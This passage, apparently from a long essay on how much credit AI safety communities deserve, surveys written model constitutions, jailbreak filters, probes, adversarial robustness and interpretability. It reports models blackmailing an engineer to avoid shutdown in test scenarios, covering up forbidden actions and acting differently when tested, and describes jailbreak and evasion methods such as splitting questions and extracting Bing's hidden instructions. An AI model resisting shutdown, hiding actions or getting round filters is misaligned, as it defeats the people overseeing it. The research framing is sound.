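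All these methods rely on pretraining. As Transformer points out, a principle about being "harmless" can guide a model only if the model has already learned what the word means. Bai and colleagues found that larger models were better at telling which of two answers was less harmful. They expected models slightly larger than their 52-billion-parameter one to match reward models trained on human rankings. The method therefore became practical in about 2022 for anyone with a large enough model. This suggests that someone else would soon have developed it if these researchers had not, provided anyone else wanted to try.

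### Four teams with overlapping staff

Google had already used written rules to train a chatbot. *LaMDA* (January 2022) describes safety objectives that Google derived from its public AI Principles, such as avoiding harm and unfair bias. Workers held 8,000 conversations with the model, sometimes trying to provoke it, and other workers rated whether each reply met each objective. LaMDA learned from these ratings which of its replies to discard.

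DeepMind's Sparrow followed in September 2022, three months before Constitutional AI. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, gave it 23 rules, including bans on threats and financial advice. They showed each paid participant one rule and asked them to try to trick the model into breaking it, then judge whether it had. They trained a reward model to predict these judgements for each rule and used it to train Sparrow with reinforcement learning. When participants tried to trick the finished model, it broke the targeted rule in 8 per cent of conversations.

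OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave, in May 2024. That made four teams in a little over two years that had trained models on written rules or published such rules. This looks like strong evidence that the idea was inevitable.

But the teams were not independent. Glaese and colleagues took their overall goals from Anthropic's "helpful, honest, and harmless", and acknowledged that their rules resembled LaMDA's. Bai and colleagues thanked Maja Trebacz, one of Sparrow's four lead authors, for comments on their draft, and described their own principles as ad hoc compared with Sparrow's. In May 2023 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, with some principles borrowed from Sparrow's rules. Amelia Glaese later moved to OpenAI and is the last-named author of the deliberative alignment paper. Jan Leike moved from OpenAI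 to Anthropic and co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why*.

Hiring can spread a practice between companies even when no employee moves from one to the other. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Amodei as saying that many recruits come to Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Thezvi suspects that some candidates name the practice mainly to fit in, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters for recruitment. Amodei was talking about responsible practices in general, but if constitutions spread this way, a rival's later constitution adds to Anthropic's credit and is no evidence that the rival would have written one anyway.

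How much the overlap matters depends on whose absence we consider. If only Anthropic had been absent, Sparrow's rules would still have appeared in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec came 17 months after Constitutional AI, and Anthropic's absence would have delayed it only to the extent that OpenAI was following Anthropic's example. LaMDA is the only fairly clear evidence of what companies would have done if the whole alignment community had been absent. It is good evidence that a company would have written down what its chatbot must not say and trained it not to say those things, but it doesn't indicate whether the company would have gone further.

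### Rulebooks and explanations

Microsoft also wrote rules for commercial reasons. In February 2023 users got the Bing chatbot to reveal the hidden instructions that Microsoft placed before every conversation. These told it to avoid vague, controversial or off-topic replies, not to reproduce copyrighted song lyrics, and to keep the instructions confidential. Governments would have wanted rules as well. A Chinese technical standard of February 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk in model outputs and calls for providers to keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords to block, much like the blacklist in Davidmanheim's quiet timeline.

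It is much less clear that any of these documents would have explained its reasons, required honesty, or asked the model to accept human oversight. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 does all three at length. It addresses Claude directly and gives reasons for most of its requests. For example, it says that Claude should not tell even white lies, and it explains why Claude should let people correct or stop it even when Claude is confident in its own judgement.

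| Document | Intended reader | What it typically asks for | Human control of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow's rules (2022) | Paid raters | No threats, no financial advice | Not covered |
| Constitutional AI's principles (2022) | An AI judge | The answer a wise, ethical and polite person would give | Not covered |
| Bing's hidden instructions (2023) | The chatbot | Relevant, uncontroversial replies | Not covered |
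| OpenAI's Model Spec (since 2024) | Staff, the public and the models | OpenAI's rules before developers' instructions, and those before users' | Later versions forbid the model to pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown |
| Anthropic's constitution (2026) | Claude | Good judgement, with reasons | Comes before Claude's other values |

Alignment researchers wrote the two documents from 2022, but both look more like content-moderation policies than like the 2026 constitution. Glaese and colleagues replaced "honest" with "correct" because their methods did not address honesty directly. The community added the constitution's distinctive form later, at companies that were already selling chatbots, so it did not establish that form by being first.

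This weakens the case for speedup credit, since having a list of banned statements three months or a year earlier did not produce a passage on oversight. But it helps the case for enablement, because in this small sample passages on oversight appear only in documents from companies with many alignment researchers. Customers also seem unlikely to have requested an argument that a model should accept correction from people less capable than itself.

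Customers would have asked for something close to it, though. A business that lets an agent work on its computers wants the agent to stay within its permissions, report its failures truthfully and stop when told. A commercial rulebook would very likely have included these points, probably before 2026, because customers complain when agents delete files or invent results. The community can more plausibly claim credit for the reasoning behind the instructions and for extending them to situations that no customer has met.

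### Does the form change behaviour?

Early experiments suggested that the wording made little difference. Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles used for the rewriting and found no significant effect on harmlessness. The model's criticisms were often wrong, and larger models did about as well when they rewrote their answers without criticising them first. In October 2023 Anthropic tested a constitution with one principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models learned generally harmless behaviour from it, although longer constitutions gave finer control over particular harms.

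Sparrow's results favoured detailed rules. Raters who checked conversations against specific rules agreed with one another more than raters who judged whether anything harmful had been said (0.53 against 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An automatic classifier that checked each rule separately could tell a conversation with a violation from one without 85 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a single all-purpose classifier. But when participants looked for harm in general, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained a kind of harm that no specific rule covered.

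None of this compares rules with reasons, though Kutasov and colleagues come closer. They used fictional scenarios in which Claude works as an agent with a strong goal and discovers an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22 per cent of the time, averaged over three scenarios. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declines a very similar temptation lowered the rate only to 15 per cent.

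Kutasov and colleagues then produced new examples by adding instructions that encouraged the AI to think about its values, and deleted those instructions before training. The AI again declined every time, but was more likely to explain why. Training on these examples lowered the rate to about 3 per cent, or to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much data.

A less obvious set of examples, in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, worked just as well with one twenty-eighth of the data. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution at hand. Without the rewrite, the rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

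These large effects support the idea that training on reasons works better than training on actions alone, but they do not measure what a constitution adds beyond a rulebook. The rewritten answers benefited from a second attempt as well as from the constitution, and Kutasov and colleagues did not report what happens if the model rewrites its answers to fit a plain list of rules. A company without an alignment team could also have found by trial and error that explained answers make better training data.

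The experiments with documents and stories test the constitution more directly, because neither mentions the test scenarios specifically. Training on both cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Conversations with the same content as the documents taught the model less about the constitution. In separate runs on a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Also in May 2026, Anthropic reported similar findings on model spec midtraining, which teaches a model the content of its specification before the rest of its alignment training and improved how the model generalised from that later training. If that holds widely, two companies could train on identical examples of good behaviour and get different results because their models had first learned different documents.

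*Interpretability team priorities update*, by Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is much less encouraging. It says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In an example from Kutasov and colleagues, training on imitation test scenarios brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations the model still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. They also found that Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. Even Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, as if it had learned about a character without fully adopting it.

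So both can be right if most alignment training generalises badly and Kutasov and colleagues found some of the exceptions. But Anthropic has used their methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5, and Lindsey, writing seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, still lists attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions among the recent conduct of Claude and other AI systems. A good score on three invented scenarios therefore leaves a lot of behaviour untested, though it still has some value. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study in which models behaved differently in tests than in real use, but those that did better in tests also tended to do better in real use.

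A long set of rules is also harder to apply consistently. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges whether an answer broke a rule, first giving them that rule alone and then a whole set of rules. In one case, a chatbot says that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 flags this as a violation of the Model Spec's rule on regulated advice when given only that rule, but not when given the whole Model Spec. Every judge tested became less consistent as the set of rules grew, nearly always by becoming more lenient. Training the judge and clarifying the rules both improved consistency, but asking the judge to reason in a structured way did not reliably improve it.

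Sparrow's raters and Bai and colleagues' AI judge avoided this problem by considering one rule at a time. A long document that balances many values cannot always be applied that way, and its values may conflict. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that more than 300,000 test questions, which forced models from four companies to choose between values, had exposed thousands of contradictions and ambiguities in the companies' specifications. Although the long document is the better form, a short rulebook would partly avoid these weaknesses, so a fair estimate of enablement credit has to subtract them.

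### If a similar document had come a year later

Suppose a model trained on rules alone misbehaves in 15 per cent of some kind of dilemma, and a model trained on reasons in 3 per cent. These rates come from the test scenarios, and nobody knows the rates in ordinary use. With 1,000 such dilemmas a year, training on reasons prevents 120 incidents a year. If nobody else would have written a document with reasons, and such documents stay in use for 20 years, the community gets credit for preventing 2,400 incidents. If someone else would have written a similar document a year later, it gets credit for preventing 120.

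For an irreversible accident, the one-year lead matters only if the need date falls within that year. Suppose the need date is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten years, and companies face one decisive dilemma when it comes. The credit is then 0.1 × 12, or 1.2 percentage points.

Lock-in changes these figures a lot. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that companies would have kept the bare rulebook, once established, for ten years despite better alternatives, and a 70 per cent chance that they would have replaced it after one year.

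| What would have happened otherwise | Expected years of benefit | Incidents prevented | Fall in the chance of an irreversible accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A similar document one year later | 1 | 120 | 1.2 points |
| The same, with a 30 per cent chance of ten years' lock-in | 3.7 | 444 | 4.4 points |

About four-fifths of the credit in the second row comes from the chance of lock-in.

The companies' record suggests that the texts are easy to replace. Anthropic went from 16 ad hoc principles to a borrowed list and then to a long argument in a little over three years, and OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times. The tests and training data based on a text are harder to change. OpenAI tests its GPT-6.2 models for violations of the Model Spec, and Anthropic splits its constitution into sections to generate training conversations, so each company would have to redo some of this work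 if it changed its approach. That might delay a change by months but would hardly prevent one for ten years.

Pretraining could create a longer-lasting kind of lock-in. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude blackmailed people partly because, where its safety training had gaps, it fell back on what it had learned about AIs from earlier writing, including science fiction. Writing about AIs now includes published constitutions, commentary on them and conversations with models trained on them, and other companies can collect it too. If early documents shape what later models learn about what AIs are like, a community that wrote a good one first would keep some credit even after everyone had replaced the text. Nobody has yet measured how strong this effect is outside experiments that add such documents on purpose.

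## Robustness and anomaly-detection research, and the filters on deployed models

RLHF and written principles change the model itself, so people who want something dangerous from it look for wordings, called jailbreaks, that get round the training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried several thousand jailbreaks on a Claude model with ordinary safety training, and the model refused only 14 per cent of them. Companies therefore also run misuse filters, which are classifiers separate from the model.

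Some parts of the filters on deployed models come from academic ML safety, whose researchers were studying hostile and unfamiliar inputs years before ChatGPT. But internet companies already had long experience moderating content, and alignment researchers helped build the best-documented filters.

### Small changes that fool a network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. By 2004, spammers could get messages past trained email filters, and in 2013 and 2014 researchers showed that image-recognition networks had a similar weakness. Someone with a copy of the network can calculate how its error depends on each pixel, then change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. The network can then label a photo of a cat as guacamole, even though it still looks like a cat to a person.

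Adversarial training is the best-known defence. For each training image x with correct label y, the developer searches for the small change δ that makes the network's error L as large as possible. The developer then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the error on the altered image. Training therefore looks for the weights that minimise the average, over all the images, of

max L(θ, x + δ, y), where δ changes no pixel by more than 8/255 of its full range

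The limit of 8/255 is a convention that lets researchers compare defences on equal terms. Even so, many published defences did well against the attacks their inventors had tried but failed against attacks designed specifically to beat them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) set out principles for more rigorous tests and noted that an attacker can reduce a network with better-than-human accuracy to random guessing. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that even this simplified pixel problem is still largely unsolved after a decade of work.

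### Inputs unlike the training data

A classifier usually gives a probability for each possible label, and the highest one serves as its confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91 per cent. That figure is useless on its own, but networks tend to be even more confident on the kind of input they were built for, so a score that is low relative to those for other inputs is a warning sign.

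Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this by measuring how often a model was more confident about a random familiar input than about a random unfamiliar one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The figure was 95 per cent for a network that had learned ten kinds of object, with photographs of scenes as the unfamiliar inputs. It was only 61 per cent for a program that had learned grammar from newspaper text, with blog posts as the unfamiliar inputs. Blog posts are much more similar to newspaper text than scenes are to objects.

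*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits this paper with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with showing how to test for it by reusing existing datasets. Other researchers improved on it within eight months. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reported cutting the share of unfamiliar images that went undetected from 34.7 to 4.3 per cent.

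An anomaly detector can't do the job of a misuse filter, because a request for help with a weapon may use familiar words and a harmless poem in a rare dialect may look unusual. A filter has to distinguish harmful text from harmless text, so companies train it on labelled examples of both.

### Why chatbots are harder to defend

Rando and colleagues argue that language models have made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. An image classifier that labels a cat as guacamole is plainly mistaken, but there is no formal definition of a harmful answer. There is also no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, because an attacker can type anything. The calculation that finds the worst pixel changes works poorly on words, which can't change by a tiny amount. People still find better attacks than programs do, so developers can't train against the worst case the way adversarial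 training requires.

Testing has become less reliable too. Researchers often use another language model to classify answers as harmful or harmless. If a filter resembles that model, the two will miss the same attacks, and the filter will get a nearly perfect score. Companies also change their systems without notice, so outsiders may not be able to repeat a result.

Rando and colleagues discuss several replies to this pessimism. One is that preventing jailbreaks could be easier than the pixel problem, since a model should *never* explain how to build a bomb, whereas an image classifier still has to output "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole. But people can split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. Another reply is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but say that the worst case has hardly improved,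 and that rare successes matter more as models become more capable. That is a good reason not to call the problem solved, but a weaker reason to think that filters achieve little, because a filter that takes days of skilled work to bypass will stop most attackers.

Anthropic's experience fits the argument about training. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that the benefits of fine-tuning a model on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code. This was one reason they built separate classifiers.

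### From a list of rules to a filter

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers start from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden in one subject. In chemistry, the list allows explaining school lessons but forbids acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers for every category. Software then translates, rephrases and disguises them, and another model adds new jailbreak attempts. The allowed examples are meant to stop the classifier from blocking every mention of a chemical.

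Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned two classifiers on this material. One reads the request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops there.

The researchers tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get answers to all ten of their questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 180 people spent more than 3,000 hours in total on serious attempts. Nobody got all ten answers, even at half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, too much for use in a product.

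A later version covered only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent, and it blocked over 95 per cent of the jailbreaks in an automated test. Participants in the bounty programme never attacked this version, so their 3,000 hours of work provide little evidence of how well it would have held up.

The earlier output classifier checked the answer without the request, so it could miss a harmful answer that looked harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that checks the request and answer together. This was more robust but used 50% more compute, so they added a lighter check that runs first.

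That check is a probe. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

A high z means that the activations look like those from harmful exchanges. The system averages z over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a classifier built from a small Claude model, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Together they do better than either alone, apparently because they make different mistakes.

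In the table, a serious flaw is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Anthropic system | Serious flaws found | Flaws per million test queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 19 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for request and answer | 2 | 9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
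| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is far better established than the last improvement in robustness. Testers sent the final system about 198,000 queries. If it had the same rate of flaws as the system in the row above, they would have expected to find 1.7 flaws, with about an even chance of finding one or none. Skilled attackers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

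On a service with 100 million requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent would mean 50,000 refusals a day, and probably very few of them would go to people building weapons. Chemists would be refused more often than most people because they ask more questions about chemicals.

Companies can reduce the harm from a classifier's mistakes. When the classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable flag a request about cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model answers it and the user gets a notice. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a LessWrong post, criticized additional safeguards that were meant to keep the model from speeding up AI development and that worked without telling the user. Anthropic then made these visible too. Commenters said the change came with many more false alarms, and one lost access to the stronger model while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper.

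### Google's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in the same month as the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Google now uses such probes in its products. These requests are hard to identify because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

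The main obstacle was distribution shift, a central topic in academic ML safety. Training on very long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so Kramár and colleagues wanted probes that could be trained on short requests and still work on prompts of up to a million tokens. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. If ten tokens score 5 and the other 999,990 score −1, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses the attack. The new probes score short stretches of text separately and keep the highest score, which is 5 in this example.

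| Test | Simple averaging probe | Google's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks rewritten by an AI to avoid detection missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

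The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. Sending the 8 per cent of requests the probe was least certain about to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty overlap. The bottom row is consistent with Rando and colleagues, since better design solved the problem of length but not that of an opponent who adapts.

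Kramár and colleagues also had AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to improve programs, try about 2,500 probe designs. It started from a published design and closed roughly half the gap between that design's performance and the best possible. In both of the designs they selected from its output, AlphaEvolve had arrived at the trick of keeping the highest score. If no human had thought of that trick, an automated search would probably have found it only a little later, but only if someone had already assembled the test data and decided how to weigh false alarms against missed attacks.

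### Where the parts came from

The basic method comes from content moderation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers that work with human reviewers to enforce the company's usage policy, including against spam. Sharma and colleagues mention earlier moderation classifiers, including one from 2023 that used artificial training examples. Companies would have built filters of this kind anyway, because they needed them.

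The alignment community's contribution is clearest in the purpose of the weapons filters. According to Anthropic's report on these safeguards, its safety policy required the company to make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it for such weapons, which few customers would ask for. The method of turning written rules into training data follows Anthropic's earlier work on constitutional AI. Jan Leike and Ethan Perez, who worked on the classifiers, are alignment researchers, as are Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda, who advised Google's project.

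Academic work supplied several smaller parts. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 as an interpretability tool for finding out what information a network holds at each layer. The practice of running a check that takes little compute before one that takes more goes back at least to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images. Anthropic used WildChat, a research collection of real chatbot conversations, to help set its thresholds, and used academic question sets to check for wrongful refusals.

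A looser form of adversarial training is also still in use. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company responds to a new jailbreak by generating similar ones and training a new classifier on them. The cycle of attack and retraining is the same as for images, but nobody can calculate the worst attack here, so the developer trains against the attacks people have found so far.

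The testing practices are harder to credit to one research community. Anthropic told its testers how the system worked and which of their answers had succeeded, much as academics insist on testing against attackers who know the defence. But computer security has a much older rule that a system should stay secure even when its design is known, and software companies paid bounties for bugs long before they had language models.

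Citations do not settle such questions. Cunningham and colleagues cite both *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* and a textbook on security engineering for the point that attackers adapt to defences. They could have learned it from either, or from experience. Citations can also miss real dependence. Javier Rando commented on the first classifier paper, and both he and Nicholas Carlini, who is well known for breaking academic defences, now work at Anthropic. If people like them notice flaws that others would miss, the academic community may have contributed most by training researchers, which does not show up in citations.

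The two communities were also never fully separate. Hendrycks and Gimpel open their paper by citing a 2016 survey of AI safety problems by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others, and write that knowing when a model is wrong is "of great concern to AI Safety".

Without academic ML safety, companies would probably still have had misuse filters at about the same time. The filters might have cost more to run for a year or two, and fewer people would have known how to test them properly with attacks before release. Academic ML safety therefore earns mostly speedup credit, with some enablement credit for better tests. Without the alignment community, companies would probably have built moderation filters aimed at abuse, fraud and embarrassment instead. Strong protection against weapons questions would probably have come only after a law or a frightening incident. The alignment community therefore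 earns more of its credit for enablement, and more of that credit depends on whether such an incident would have come first.

### Does safety come free with capability?

If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, it might soon have improved without any safety researchers. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for such scores. They gave a range of models a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined the results into one capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means identical order, 0 means no relation, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

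| Area | What the tests measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with preferences | Which answers people or AI judges prefer | 62% to 79% |
| Ethics | Knowledge of everyday moral judgements | 82% |
| Ethics | Harmful conduct in text games; flattery | −50%; −67% |
| Bias | Stereotypes and unequal decisions | −37% to 33% |
| Truthfulness | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
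| Scalable oversight | Hard science questions; long passages | 78%; 89% |
| Calibration | Whether confidence matches accuracy | 20% |
| Robustness | Fixed sets of difficult texts or images | 46% to 98% |
| Robustness | Jailbreaks and calculated attacks | −43% to −28% |
| Dangerous knowledge | *Not* knowing facts useful for weapons or hacking | −88% to −81% |

Better models solved many of the fixed collections of difficult examples in academic robustness research, but they were no more resistant to jailbreaks or to the pixel attacks that adversarial training addresses. Anomaly detection is missing from this comparison because Ren and colleagues did not cover it.

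Ren and colleagues call presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing", and conclude that alignment theory is a poor guide to what to work on. Dan Hendrycks, the senior author, is a leading figure in the rival approach, but the results also count against tests he helped to create, including the one on moral knowledge. Their verdict on scalable oversight is less fair, because although hard science questions measure knowledge, oversight researchers use them to compare ways of supervising the *same* model. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers soon stop following such rules about how to use a test.

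Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, repeated part of the exercise with newer models. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks was 8 per cent among 21 models and 34 per cent among 41, a difference that could be chance. After they adjusted for capability, the company that made a model still accounted for roughly half of the variation in resistance. This suggests that resistance depends heavily on a company's choices, though not on which community its staff belong to.

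Wang and colleagues also found that one safety test for AI agents cannot replace another. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, ranked safest of 18 on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, which counts failed attempts as safe. The same model ranked last on a test of recognising harmless behaviour. In an early result from seven models, those that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other (a correlation of −0.64), but this pattern disappeared among 18 models.

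A high correlation suggests a short counterfactual delay, but doesn't prove one. If each generation of models scores exactly one point higher on a safety test than the last, the correlation is perfect, but models that score 60 and need 90 will take 30 generations to get there. The more capable models may also come from companies that spend more on safety, in which case improvements due to safety work are attributed to capability. A low correlation doesn't prove a long delay either, because companies can pay for protections that capability alone doesn't bring. Filters, for example, sit outside the models that Ren and colleagues tested, and Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers built from larger models worked better. A filter may therefore improve with capability even if the model it protects doesn't become safer.

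### Dividing credit for one filter

Suppose a filter prevents 100 incidents, and that it needs both a testing method from academics and an alignment team willing to build it. If either community were missing, there would be no filter and all 100 incidents would happen. Each community can therefore truthfully claim 100 per cent of the credit, and their claims add up to 200 per cent.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a total in 1953. Imagine the communities arriving one after the other, credit each with what its arrival adds, and average over every possible order. For two communities A and B, with v for the value that a group achieves,

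A's share = ½ [v(A) − v(nobody)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

Here each community's share is ½ × 0 + ½ × 100, or 50 incidents, and the shares add up to the right total. Suppose instead that either community could have built a filter nearly as good by itself.

| | The filter needs both | Either could nearly manage alone |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents prevented by one community alone | 0 | 90 |
| Incidents prevented by both | 100 | 100 |
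| Lost if one community disappears | 100 | 10 |
| Sum of the two separate credits | 200% | 20% |
| Shapley share of each | 50 | 50 |

The Shapley shares are the same in both columns, but a funder should care a great deal which column is true. If the academic community is about to lose its only grant, the loss is 100 incidents in one case and 10 in the other, and neither matches its Shapley share of 50. If both communities will survive anyway, the funder needs to know what *more* money would add, which can't be worked out from these figures. Shapley's method is therefore a poor way to choose the next grant, though it is reasonable for splitting a prize for past work.

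The shares also depend on how people group the contributors into parties. Suppose the alignment community consists of two organisations, and the filter needs both of them as well as the academics. If they are counted as three parties instead of two, each gets a third, and the alignment community's share rises from 50% to 67% although nobody has done anything different.

Adding the moderation engineers makes the example more realistic. Suppose they can prevent 40 incidents on their own with an ordinary filter, and that neither research community can build anything without them. All three groups together can prevent 100. If adding only one community to the engineers prevents no more incidents, the engineers' share is 60 and each community's is 20. But if the engineers and academics together would have prevented 80, the shares become 67 for the engineers, 27 for the academics and 7 for the alignment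 community. Changing this one guess about a filter that nobody built cuts the alignment community's share by two-thirds.

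## Interpretability and the auditing of models

The probes in misuse filters detect that a model is processing something like a request for a weapon, but they don't show what the model does with it. Interpretability researchers try to work that out, and they hope auditors will one day be able to examine a model before release and find a harmful goal that none of its answers had revealed. There is a good case that the alignment community gave this field its present form, but it is much less clear how much protection the field provides.

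### From pixels to features

Academics were explaining the predictions of neural networks long before ChatGPT. Their attribution methods estimate which parts of an input mattered most to one output, such as the pixels that led a network to label a photo as a cat. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* mentions one such method from 2013, which its inventors, Zeiler and Fergus, used to find one of the best image classifiers of the time.

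Mechanistic interpretability goes further than attribution methods and tries to reconstruct the steps of a model's computation. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei credits Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who had worked at Google and OpenAI, as one of the first to attempt this systematically. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, an attribution method might show that the word "Dallas" mattered. Anthropic's researchers traced how "Dallas" activates an internal representation of Texas, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin".

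The main obstacle is that most neurons in a language model each respond to several unrelated concepts. This happens because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a tiny model has two neurons and three concepts. It can represent the concepts as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), three directions equally far apart. If only one concept is present at a time, the two neurons' values identify it, even though the first neuron responds to all three concepts and the second to two of them.

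A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the separate concepts. It turns the model's activations, a, into a much longer list of strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative. Each strength belongs to a *feature* with its own direction d, and the SAE uses these to rebuild the activations:

â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Researchers train it to minimise

|a − â|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises using many features at once, so most strengths end up at zero. In the tiny model, a good SAE would represent the activations (−1, 1.74) as the second concept with a strength of about 2. People, or more often another AI system, then label each feature from the text that activates it.

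Anthropic found more than 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for music that expresses discontent. When its researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations, so at least some features influence what a model does. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

### Would companies have looked inside anyway?

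In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews criticised effective altruists for worrying about a technology that did not exist. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) admits that this was a mistake and names Olah among the people whose early bet on AI succeeded. A sceptical reader replied that being right about AI's progress is different from making AI safer. The reader argued that companies would have studied the insides of their models anyway, because customers don't want a black box.

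Another participant responded by comparing a rough count of citations to each company's recent interpretability papers with an outside rating of its safety practices. Anthropic and Google DeepMind were ahead of OpenAI, and everyone else was far behind. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* similarly lists interpretability teams at those three companies but none at Meta or xAI.

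Meta's and xAI's customers have as much reason to dislike black boxes as Anthropic's do, so customer demand alone doesn't explain the difference. The number of staff who worry about hidden goals explains it better, though with so few companies to compare, the difference could also be due to a few individuals. Olah, for example, co-founded Anthropic, which made interpretability central from the start.

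There is commercial demand for interpretability. Amodei notes that lenders can't use opaque models for mortgage decisions because the law requires them to explain those decisions, and he says Anthropic will try to sell interpretability to industries like this. But a rejected applicant mainly wants to know which facts in the application counted against them, and attribution methods address that more directly. Searching a model for hidden goals requires different methods. Without the alignment community, customers would probably have paid for more of the older academic kind of explanation.

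Universities would have supplied some of the rest. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Harvard, MIT and King's College London as well as from AI companies and alignment organisations. Interpretability also attracts people for reasons unrelated to AI risk, since it offers well-defined projects and teaches skills that machine-learning employers want. According to the interviewer Rob Wiblin, the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

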